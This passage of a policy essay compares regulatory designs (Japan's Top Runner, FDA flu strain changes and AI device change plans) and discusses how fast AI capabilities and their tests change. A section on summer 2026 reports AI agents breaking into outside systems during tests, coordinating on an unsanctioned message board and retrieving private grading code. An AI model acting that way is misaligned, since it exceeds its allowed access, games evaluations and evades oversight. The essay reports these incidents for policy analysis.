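
The industry considered this step possible but not certain, so the group counted half of it, or 11%:

target = 0.00191 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.00170 watts per gigabyte

The target year was fiscal 2023, which left time for two four-year development cycles after 2015. In an invented example, a manufacturer ships 600 units that use 0.0015 watts per gigabyte and 400 that use 0.0020. Its average is 0.6 × 0.0015 + 0.4 × 0.0020 = 0.0017, so it just complies, although two fifths of its units miss the target.

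The target was 68% below the average unit of 2015 but only 11% below the best, so nearly all of the required improvement could come from matching a unit already on sale. For storage units that use only smaller drives, the group foresaw no new techniques and set the target at the level of the best existing models. Top Runner therefore forces new technology only in step 3, and sometimes not even there. APEC's *Household Applicances in Japan and the Philippines* similarly criticises the programme for encouraging incremental rather than innovative change.

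The exclusions in step 2 support the same conclusion. A Californian Top Runner programme in 1990 would have based its standard on the cleanest petrol car and excluded the electric car as an oddity. This would have spared CARB much embarrassment but done nothing to advance batteries.

Top Runner's penalties are mild. METI can advise a manufacturer that misses the target, then name it publicly, then give it an order, and finally fine it up to one million yen, less than the possible fine for a single car under the US law of 1970. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* calls the penalties "quite weak" but argues that government punishment would seriously damage a firm's reputation.

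### Expected and achieved gains

When the government sets a target, it also works out how much the average product will improve if manufacturers meet it. The first televisions in the programme, which had cathode-ray tubes, used an average of 140 kilowatt-hours a year in fiscal 1997. Meeting the target would cut this by 16.4%, to about 117. The TV Sets and Video Cassette Recorders Evaluation Standard Subcommittee reported that the average had fallen by 25.7%, to 104, in fiscal 2003.

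Most products did at least as well. The table uses government figures from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), by Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ), and from Kim's *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (2025).

| Product | Period (fiscal years) | Expected gain | Achieved gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
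| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

bigEE gives an average expected gain of 35% and an average achieved gain of 48% across 13 products in METI's 2010 figures. These averages combine falls in energy use for some products with rises in performance per unit of energy for others, such as cars. APEC's *Japan's Energy Efficiency Standards and Labeling Program, and the Compliance Issues* (2012) gives the example of a car that goes from 10 to 15 kilometres per litre, which counts as a 50% gain but saves only 33% of the fuel. By the same calculation, the 48.8% gain for passenger cars is a fuel saving of about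 a third.

In the 2015 brochure's table, 22 of 26 lines show a gain above the forecast, one matches it and three fall short, including both small and large air conditioners. This contradicts the brochure's statement that every product category beat expectations.

The overshoot is good for Japan's electricity bills, but it isn't strong evidence of forcing. If manufacturers were straining to reach a target, most should end up near it. Copying machines improved by more than twice the expected amount, which suggests that the target was easy or that something else drove the improvement. The forecasts rely heavily on information from the industry, which has an obvious reason to be cautious about what it can achieve. The figures also compare each product only with its own past, so they cannot show what would have happened without the programme.

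The air conditioners may be better evidence of a demanding standard. Their efficiency rose by 67.8% in the first round, just above the forecast of 66.1%, and small models fell short in the second. Their targets seem to have been close to or beyond what manufacturers could do.

### Computers and disk drives

Computers and disk drives changed faster than anything else in the programme. In December 1998, officials planned an early review, using fiscal 2001 figures, because the technology was advancing so quickly. According to the General Resources Energy Investigation Committee's *Computer and Hard Disk Drive Judging Standards Subcommittee Final Report* (2003), many products had already met targets that were not due until fiscal 2005. The average computer's power use per million calculations had fallen to about a twenty-fifth of its 1997 level, and the average disk drive's power use per gigabyte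 had fallen to a tenth.

The planned review found the problem in good time, but the remedy was slow. The subcommittee left the old targets in place until 2005 and proposed new ones for fiscal 2007. According to JEITA (2018), the electronics industry's trade association, the government did not issue the legal notice for the new targets until March 2006. Manufacturers faced no tighter targets for about five years after they had surpassed the first ones.

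Later rounds came closer, as the official figures show.

| Period (fiscal years) | Computers: expected | Computers: achieved | Disk drives: expected | Disk drives: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 69% | 81% | 71% | 86% |
| 2007–2011 | 77.9% | 85% | 75.8% | 75.9% |

Percentages this high can hide large differences. In 2007 the average disk drive used 0.020 watts per gigabyte, half the target of 0.040. In 2011 it used 0.00457, just under the target of 0.00460. Servers accounted for most of the unexpected gain in the 2011 results for computers, improving by 85% when officials had expected about 62%. Personal computers improved by 84%, as forecast.

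The standard probably forced little of this. The 2003 report credits it with an "extraordinarily effective function". The General Resources Energy Investigation Committee's *Computer and Hard Disk Drive Judging Standards Subcommittee Final Report* (2009) also praises the method, but explains the gains by more efficient power supplies, processors with several cores, smaller disks and denser recording. Customers all over the world were paying for faster processors and higher-capacity disks, and a Japanese efficiency rule is unlikely to have been why chip designers put four cores on a chip. The case is even clearer for disk drives. The average drive's power use rose from 11 watts to 14 between 1997 and 2001, so extra capacity more than accounted for the tenfold gain.

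The rule probably did help spread low-power modes, in which an idle computer partly switches itself off. The first standard measured computers in this mode, which spread rapidly, and the average machine's power draw in the test fell from 42 watts to 11. But the rule was not the only cause, because Energy Star, an international labelling scheme, promoted the same feature.

The close match for disk drives in 2011 could mean that the target had finally begun to constrain manufacturers, or that the forecast was good. METI reported in 2020 that gains had slowed since 2011. It had not tightened the target in that time. METI's *Magnetic Disk Units* shows that the 2011 standard applied until fiscal 2022, so the gap between target years had grown from two years in the early 2000s to twelve. For units with fewer than 12 drives, which made up about 99% of shipments but under a tenth of energy use, METI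 carried over existing numbers based on products from 2007.

### When the measure wears out

A formula based on the best product on sale can follow progress as long as it is clear what "best" means. For computers, this became unclear in several ways. Until 2009 the rules separated personal computers from servers partly by memory size. The reviewers had raised the dividing line from 4 to 6 gigabytes in 2003, but six years later some personal computers had already passed it. The 2009 report also found that efficiency differed by a factor of 315 within one class of server, so the best product in that class was hardly comparable to the others.

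Japan had taken its measure of computer performance, "composite theoretical performance", from US export controls on processors. It is a theoretical rate of calculation. METI's *電子計算機及び磁気ディスク装置判断基準ワーキンググループ 取りまとめ*, the working group's later report on computers, explains that export officials no longer used the figure after 2007 and that chipmakers were going to stop supplying it. By then, the average computer was also well past the old target. METI therefore decided to scrap the old standard when a new one took effect. Under the new standard, servers are tested with real programs. METI's *Computers* gives the targets, which apply from fiscal 2021 for servers and 2022 for personal computers.

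The formula can also leave out new kinds of product. The 2009 report predicted that solid-state drives, which store data on chips and use less power, would probably replace disk drives, but it excluded them because they were not yet in general use. Eleven years later METI still excluded them and promised to watch how they spread. The Advisory Committee for Natural Resources and Energy's *Final Report* describes the same choice for DVD recorders with digital tuners, which officials excluded until enough were on the market. Waiting makes sense if the aim is to compare similar goods fairly, but it means that the standard covers a new technology only after it has sold widely without the standard's help.

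The formula also does not account for harms that its metric omits. Top Runner exists to save energy, but a target in watts per gigabyte does not limit total energy use. Japanese shipments of disk drives rose from 7.3 million in fiscal 1997 to about 8 million in fiscal 2001. Multiplying shipments by the power each drive used gives a total of about 80 megawatts for the new drives of 1997 and 111 megawatts for those of 2001, an increase of almost 40%. The official measure improved tenfold over the same period.

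AI servers raise a similar difficulty. According to METI's report on computers, the new server test can hardly rate machines for advanced deep learning and AI. The working group accepted this because most servers at the time ran business software, shared files or served web pages. That was a fair description of the market, but it means the rule poorly covers a use of servers that has since grown very quickly.

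California's quota worked better against a new harm, partly by luck. In 1990 CARB was trying to reduce smog, not greenhouse gases, as Legal Planet points out. When climate change became the bigger concern, electric cars helped with that too. The very clean petrol cars that CARB allowed from 1998 did not, because an engine can emit almost no smog-forming gases and still emit as much carbon dioxide as before. The original quota, which almost nobody could meet, therefore suited the new problem better than the version CARB had adapted to the technology of the day.

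## Flu vaccines and medical software approved in advance to change

California and Japan had to write a new rule each time technology overtook the old one or fell short of it. US medical regulators use another method for seasonal flu vaccines and some medical devices that use AI, because these products change often. They approve a procedure for changing the product, and each new version then needs only a much smaller check. Neither regime is technology-forcing, because neither requires firms to make a better product than they already know how to make. But both let products change quickly while keeping them under oversight.

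### The yearly flu vaccine

A flu vaccine prepares the immune system to recognise the surface proteins of particular strains. Because the viruses keep mutating, manufacturers often have to replace the strains. Laboratories around the world collect and compare viruses all year. The World Health Organization (WHO) holds meetings each February to choose strains for the northern winter and each September for the southern one, as WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) explains. The cycle for the northern winter of 2026–27 ran roughly as follows.

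| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2026 | WHO recommends three strains |
| 12 March | Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommend strains for the US |
| 26 March | The European Medicines Agency publishes the EU's recommendations |
| Spring | Manufacturers produce the new strains and apply to change their licences |
| About 1 July | Usual date of US approval for one major brand, Flucelvax |
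| Autumn | Vaccination begins |

According to the FDA's *Influenza Vaccine Composition for the 2026-2027 U.S. Influenza Season* (2026), the advisers considered which viruses were circulating, how people's antibodies had responded to the previous vaccine, and whether suitable strains and laboratory reagents were available. Making the vaccine requires a strain that can be grown and reagents to measure the dose. The approval date in the table comes from PharmaNow, a trade publication, which reports the same timing every year since at least 2024.

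Changing the strains is a small legal step because each manufacturer already holds a licence for its vaccine. The FDA expects it to file a "strain change supplement" to that licence but does not ask for a new efficacy trial. There would be no time for one, since the trial would have to count infections over a winter and the vaccine must be ready before the winter starts. Regulators rely instead on what they already know about the manufacturing process, the dose and the earlier versions.

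The procedure also survived a disruption in 2025, when the FDA's advisory meeting did not take place. Instead, the agency gathered experts from its own staff, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Defense. In *Influenza Vaccine Composition for the 2025-2026 U.S. Influenza Season*, it told manufacturers to expect no effect on the timing of the vaccine.

The strains chosen that spring were a poor match. A new branch of the H3N2 virus, subclade K, emerged in July and August 2025, after manufacturers had committed to their strains, and soon became the most common flu virus in the world. In September, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) still named H3N2 strains from 2024 for the southern hemisphere. Five months later, WHO switched to subclade K and also replaced the influenza B strain.

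Early US estimates put the vaccine's effectiveness in people aged 65 and over at 30% to 41%, lower than in previous seasons. The poor match is an obvious possible cause, but the official who presented the figures said the reason was not known (ContagionLive, 2026).

The flu virus can change materially within a few months, while each hemisphere's vaccine recipe changes once a year. It takes about seven months to go from choosing a strain to using it, and much of that time is spent on manufacturing, so a faster legal procedure would help only a little.

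Regulators may be tempted to copy such a procedure before they have enough experience to support it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA suggested that the flu process could serve as a framework for updating COVID vaccines, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine Strain Changes Could Be Made By US FDA*. The agency's advisers were to discuss when manufacturing data alone could justify a change. The FDA had said the first updated vaccines would need clinical trial data, but then chose their composition so late that manufacturers were very unlikely to have the data before the autumn campaign.

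### Change plans for AI-enabled devices

The FDA normally reviews a medical device once and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that AI software does not fit this expectation. A significant change generally requires a new submission, and the AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days to clear, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. If a firm retrained its model every three months and each version took that long, the next version would be ready before the FDA had cleared the last.

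In 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a firm cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it.

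FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance. It replaced a December 2024 version. The agency took about five years to move from the idea to final guidance. A plan has three parts.

- The **description of modifications** lists a small number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same at every hospital.
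- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer has to fix the pass marks in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a transcript of a staff briefing, adds that it should compare each modified version with the unmodified device.

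A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and it can rarely add to the conditions or patients for which the manufacturer sells the device. Even a planned change needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the plan's protocol. In one FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A firm that releases such a change without a new submission is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

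The FDA's guidance also describes a hypothetical program that reads chest X-rays and flags feeding tubes that may be in the wrong place. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on new images to detect more misplaced tubes, and to add more types of X-ray machine. The manufacturer can release the retrained model if it reaches the stated sensitivity and works equally well on the new machines. If the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to detect a collapsed lung, the FDA has to review that change first, even if the model is just as accurate, because it is a new function.

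### A lung-scan model updated under its plan

An update to Fibresolve shows how much a plan can allow. The program helps doctors tell idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from similar diseases on a CT scan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared the program's second version with the one the FDA had authorised.

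The first version used only the scan. The second added another neural network, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with that of the original. Where those details were missing, the program fell back on the first version. Both versions then assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version detected 34 of them and the second 37, so the change in sensitivity was:

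37/83 − 34/83 = 44.6% − 41.0% = +3.6 percentage points

The protocol required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 points worse than the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −1.2 to +9.1, so the update passed comfortably. It also passed on specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly cleared), which rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

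This test only checked for harm. Three extra patients are too few to show that the second version is better, and a slightly worse one could have passed. In patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. Using the same 300 patients makes the comparison precise, but if the manufacturer reuses them for every update, it may choose versions that happen to suit those patients.

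### Few manufacturers use the plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for pre-approved changes for 28 of 168 AI-enabled devices from 2024, or 17%. Innolitics counted 30 such plans among 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. The two counts may have used different methods, so they do not prove a decline, but both show that most manufacturers do not use these plans. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found the same for 2023 to 2025 and called it a "missed opportunity".

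The plans are optional, and final guidance is recent. Many manufacturers may also have no updates planned. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI, notes that firms generally lock their models after authorisation. A more troubling explanation is that even the maker of a narrow medical program finds it hard to describe next year's version in enough detail to satisfy a regulator. The figures don't show which of these matters most.

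### A frontier model with unpredicted abilities

Approving a procedure for change works for flu vaccines and medical software because the change affects a known component, the manufacturer or regulator states its range beforehand, and an accepted test predicts whether the result will be safe. By contrast, an AI developer could train a new frontier model and discover that it can find exploitable flaws in widely used software, an ability nobody had predicted.

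A new flu vaccine has new strains but is made by the same process and given at the same dose. A new frontier model usually has no comparable constant part, because the developer trains a new set of weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), often with different data and methods. The developer may keep the same filters and access controls, but these do not limit what the model has learned. Fibresolve is a partial counterexample, since its manufacturer added a neural network under a plan approved in advance. But its output was still an opinion about one disease, and this limited the change more than the choice of component did. A general-purpose model can produce almost any text or computer command.

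The range is even harder to state. The closest example in the FDA's guidance is a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the monitor to improve its accuracy and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can sell the monitor for that purpose.

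This is a sensible answer for a monitor, whose maker decides when the alarm sounds and what the label promises. It would work less well for a frontier model, because users can find and use an ability that the developer left off the label just by asking for it.

A regulator could instead define the range by test results. The plan might cover any new model that scores below a stated level on a list of dangerous tasks, and a higher score would trigger a full review. The developer would only have to detect a new ability before release, rather than predict it. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to think of the right task to test. The hospital monitor, for example, went back for review only because its manufacturer happened to notice what it could do.

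Even in medicine, the accepted tests are imperfect. Most manufacturers show that a program gives the right answer, but not that patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues state their finding in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Still, doctors can check whether a program has read the X-ray of a feeding tube correctly, while tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models are newer and less reliable.

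A mistaken prediction can also do more harm with a frontier model than with a flu vaccine. When WHO picks the wrong strain, the vaccine protects fewer people, but it does not usually leave them worse off than no vaccine would. If a developer wrongly predicts that a model is harmless, the model itself may cause damage. Some errors that are acceptable in the flu procedure would therefore be unacceptable for a frontier model.

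### The case for narrow updates

The method suits small changes to an existing model much better. A regulator could approve a frontier model together with a plan that lets the developer retrain it to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, improve its answers in certain languages, or reduce its running costs. Each update would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and the developer would keep the previous version in case it needed to restore it. A new base model, or new tools such as control of a user's computer, would need a full review.

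The best argument for approving changes in advance is safety. If every version of a model needed separate approval, a developer that found a dangerous weakness would have to wait for permission to fix it. At the median pace for AI-enabled devices in 2025, the wait would be almost five months. A plan approved in advance would let the developer release the fix as soon as it passed the tests.

Small updates can add up to a large change, but the FDA's practice of comparing each version with the unmodified device helps limit this. If each update could be 10 points worse than the one before, three updates could lose 30 points, whereas comparing each with the original keeps the total permitted loss at 10. The tests would also have to cover much more than the behaviour the developer meant to change, because retraining also alters weights that the model uses for other tasks.

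Legislators outside medicine have already adopted part of the idea. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's AI law exempts certain changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider defined them in the original one. The law does not say how detailed the definition must be, and the FDA's guidance is most useful on that point. A plan also depends on an initial approval, which US federal law does not require for frontier models.

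Borrowing the method unchanged would not force developers to create new safety technology, because a protocol like Fibresolve's requires only that an update is not much worse than the original. To force progress, a regulator could raise the pass mark over time. For example, the plan might require the model to resist 90% of a set of attacks this year and 99% in two years, even if no developer yet knew how to reach 99%. The developer could update its model freely in the meantime, but would lose that freedom if it missed the target.

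## How fast AI capabilities change and how quickly tests of them wear out

A regulator who sets a pass mark for AI models two years ahead assumes that the test will still measure something by then. The best record of how long such tests last comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Since March 2025 it has published estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. It has had to overhaul its tasks twice, and the second version stopped giving reliable readings for the best models after about four months.

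### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
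2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times (using the geometric mean).
3. It runs the AI model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the curve. If a task takes people t minutes and the model's chance of success is p, then:

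log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α represents the model's ability, and β how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. It completes a 16-minute task 77% of the time and a four-hour task 24% of the time. The longest task it completes 80% of the time takes people only 13 minutes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% ones.

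People often misread the measure. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. It also does not mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

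### Three versions in twenty months

In March 2025 the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 it was 89. Part of this change came from the new set of tasks, on which METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the trend between them steeper.

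The enlarged set soon became too easy as well. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that models could complete nearly all the tasks. That leaves too few failures to show where a model's success drops off. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

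Longer tasks would have helped, but they are slow and expensive to make. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert time, and a failed attempt gives no completion time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

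Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on test design, the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. One reason for the gap may be that models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that several measures of AI progress sped up with the "reasoning" models of 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

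Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index rather than measured by METR, and staff may give AI some problems that nobody could solve, but these objections would have to explain a 133-fold gap. A regulator who wrote a time horizon into law would need to specify the tasks in great detail.

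### What a doubling means for a deadline

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time much more than these errors do.

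For a given wait, the growth is:

growth = 2^(waiting time / doubling time)

The table applies this to METR's January estimates and to 3.6 months (110 days), which is halfway between the two faster ones.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 7 times | 13 times | 640 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 18 times | 48 times | 16,000 times |
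| 3.6 months (midpoint) | 32 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 71 times | 300 times | 1.5 million times |

Japan takes about eighteen months to set a Top Runner target. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours would double five times in that period and reach 384 hours, or almost ten working weeks. Congress gave carmakers roughly five years' notice in 1970. Over five years at the same rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to some 600 working years, and nobody could time a person on a task that long. Small differences in the doubling time also compound. After five years, the fastest estimate in the table gives a horizon over 2,000 times as long as the slowest does, so the trend is useless for setting a numerical target that far ahead.

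A model with 32 times the time horizon is not 32 times as dangerous, because danger also depends on who can use the model, what it attempts without being asked, and how well other people defend their computers. Risk might barely change for several doublings and then jump when a model becomes able to complete the last step of an attack. Ability also does not rise evenly with the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

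The exponential growth in models' time horizons may not continue. METR does not use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, so the pattern is only an observed one, with no law behind it. Growth could slow if developers run short of computing power or of tasks that computers can check, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

### Paid projects and AI research

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the weaknesses of METR's coding tasks. It tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them paid freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours. Trained evaluators judge by hand whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, when the index was new, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

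METR's tasks had become too easy to measure progress, but this index was almost too hard at first. Agents succeeded so rarely that the pass rate could barely distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, and these comparisons showed steady improvement. The index leaves out projects that require dealing with people or waiting for results, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could replace freelancers altogether.

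METR also studied whether progress is accelerating, using internal data that Anthropic gave it access to, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, and over an 18-month wait they would grow about 1,000-fold instead of 32-fold.

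Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and, in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspected one large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a more moderate rise. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump with no change in pace. The two readings are compatible, because in dprkay's version progress also sped up after the jump, to 1.63 times its earlier pace.

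Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would require. More computing power also improves models, so for overall progress to double, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour:

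increase in labour = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

She settles on roughly ten times, because the easiest discoveries go first and later ones take more work.

AI that speeds up research could help a technology-forcing standard as well as hurt it. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, a firm facing a deadline could invent safeguards faster. But safety work may gain less, because a computer can often check whether code runs and less often whether a model is safe. Regulators who look only at released models will also notice a change of pace later than developers do.

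### The intrusions of summer 2026

The danger also changed in kind, going beyond the familiar worry that a criminal will ask a model for help with hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no user had asked them to. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

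Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

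A standard that counted how often a chatbot refuses to help a hacker would have missed all of this, because no hacker was involved and the harm occurred during testing, before any check on a finished product. The carbon monoxide test has the same problem when the imaginary heater passes it while giving off formaldehyde. METR's time horizon would also have missed the harm, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not whether the model stays within their limits.

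### A limit for AI in place of grams per mile

The exhaust limit remained valid when carmakers adopted catalysts because a gram of carbon monoxide does the same harm whatever engine it comes from. A performance-based standard for AI likewise needs a measurable result that keeps its meaning as the technology changes. The success of one exhaust limit does not show that AI has such a result, especially since Coglianese reports little evidence on which rule designs work best.

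A law could cap the probability of harm. For example, it could require that a model have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a billion dollars of damage (the numbers are invented). The cap would mean the same thing for any kind of model and would cover dangers nobody had foreseen. In Coglianese's scheme, it would be a general duty with a numerical limit.

The number is the weak point. A developer can count frequent, minor harms, but not catastrophes that have never happened. If n independent trials produce no failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So a developer would need:

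n = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials

Each trial would be a year of normal use, and the model would be out of date by the end. In practice, the developer would use expert argument to estimate the probability, and an inspector would check the argument. The rule would then work much like a management-based one, even if the statute called it something else.

A rule could set a pass mark on a test, because a regulator can measure the score, as the EPA did with its driving test. That test stayed the same from model year 1975, while AI tests become too easy within months. Tests for dangerous abilities have a further problem, because a model passes by scoring below a limit. The skills that help a model find security flaws for a criminal also help it repair software for a customer, so developers will keep improving them. A fixed limit would eventually block every new frontier model unless the regulator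 raised it or let strong safeguards make up for a high score.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that even a new test would be enough, because they argue that a safety test needs a causal theory linking its result to later behaviour. Crash tests rely on the physics of force, mass and acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 30. Drug trials rely on theories about how a dose acts in bodies of different weights. Nobody has a comparable theory for the billions of parameters in an AI model. Their example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy can score perfectly by refusing whenever it hears that word. It can then still explain how to build a bomb to a child who phrases the request differently.

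The argument is right about what a perfect score can prove, but it goes too far by treating all testing alike. One reply is that a random sample can support a prediction without a causal theory. If a regulator drew test questions at random from real conversations, the share of dangerous answers would be a fair estimate of the share in similar later conversations. The estimate would fail if people searched for the rare request that gets past the model's safeguards, or if the developer gave the model new tools.

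METR's work supports another reply, which is that a stable pattern can be useful before anyone explains it. Nguyen and Fithian find that how long a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, although nobody can derive this from a model's weights. But Naam's comparison suggests that this pattern may not extend to everyday work, which is the kind of failure that Stanovsky and colleagues predict.

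A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. When a model breaks into a realistic test network, evaluators know it has that ability. Tests are therefore better suited to triggering extra safeguards than to certifying that a model is safe. Stanovsky and colleagues propose that people approve the decisions of AI systems in high-risk uses. This would limit the damage if an unsafe model passed its tests, but it would give up much of the speed for which firms buy the systems.

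A rule could also set how hard it must be to get harmful help from a model. It might require that ten skilled testers with 100 hours each fail to make the model produce a working attack on a hospital's network. The result does not depend on how the model works. Because the testers choose new ways to get past the model's safeguards each time, a developer cannot pass just by training the model to resist the methods used last year.

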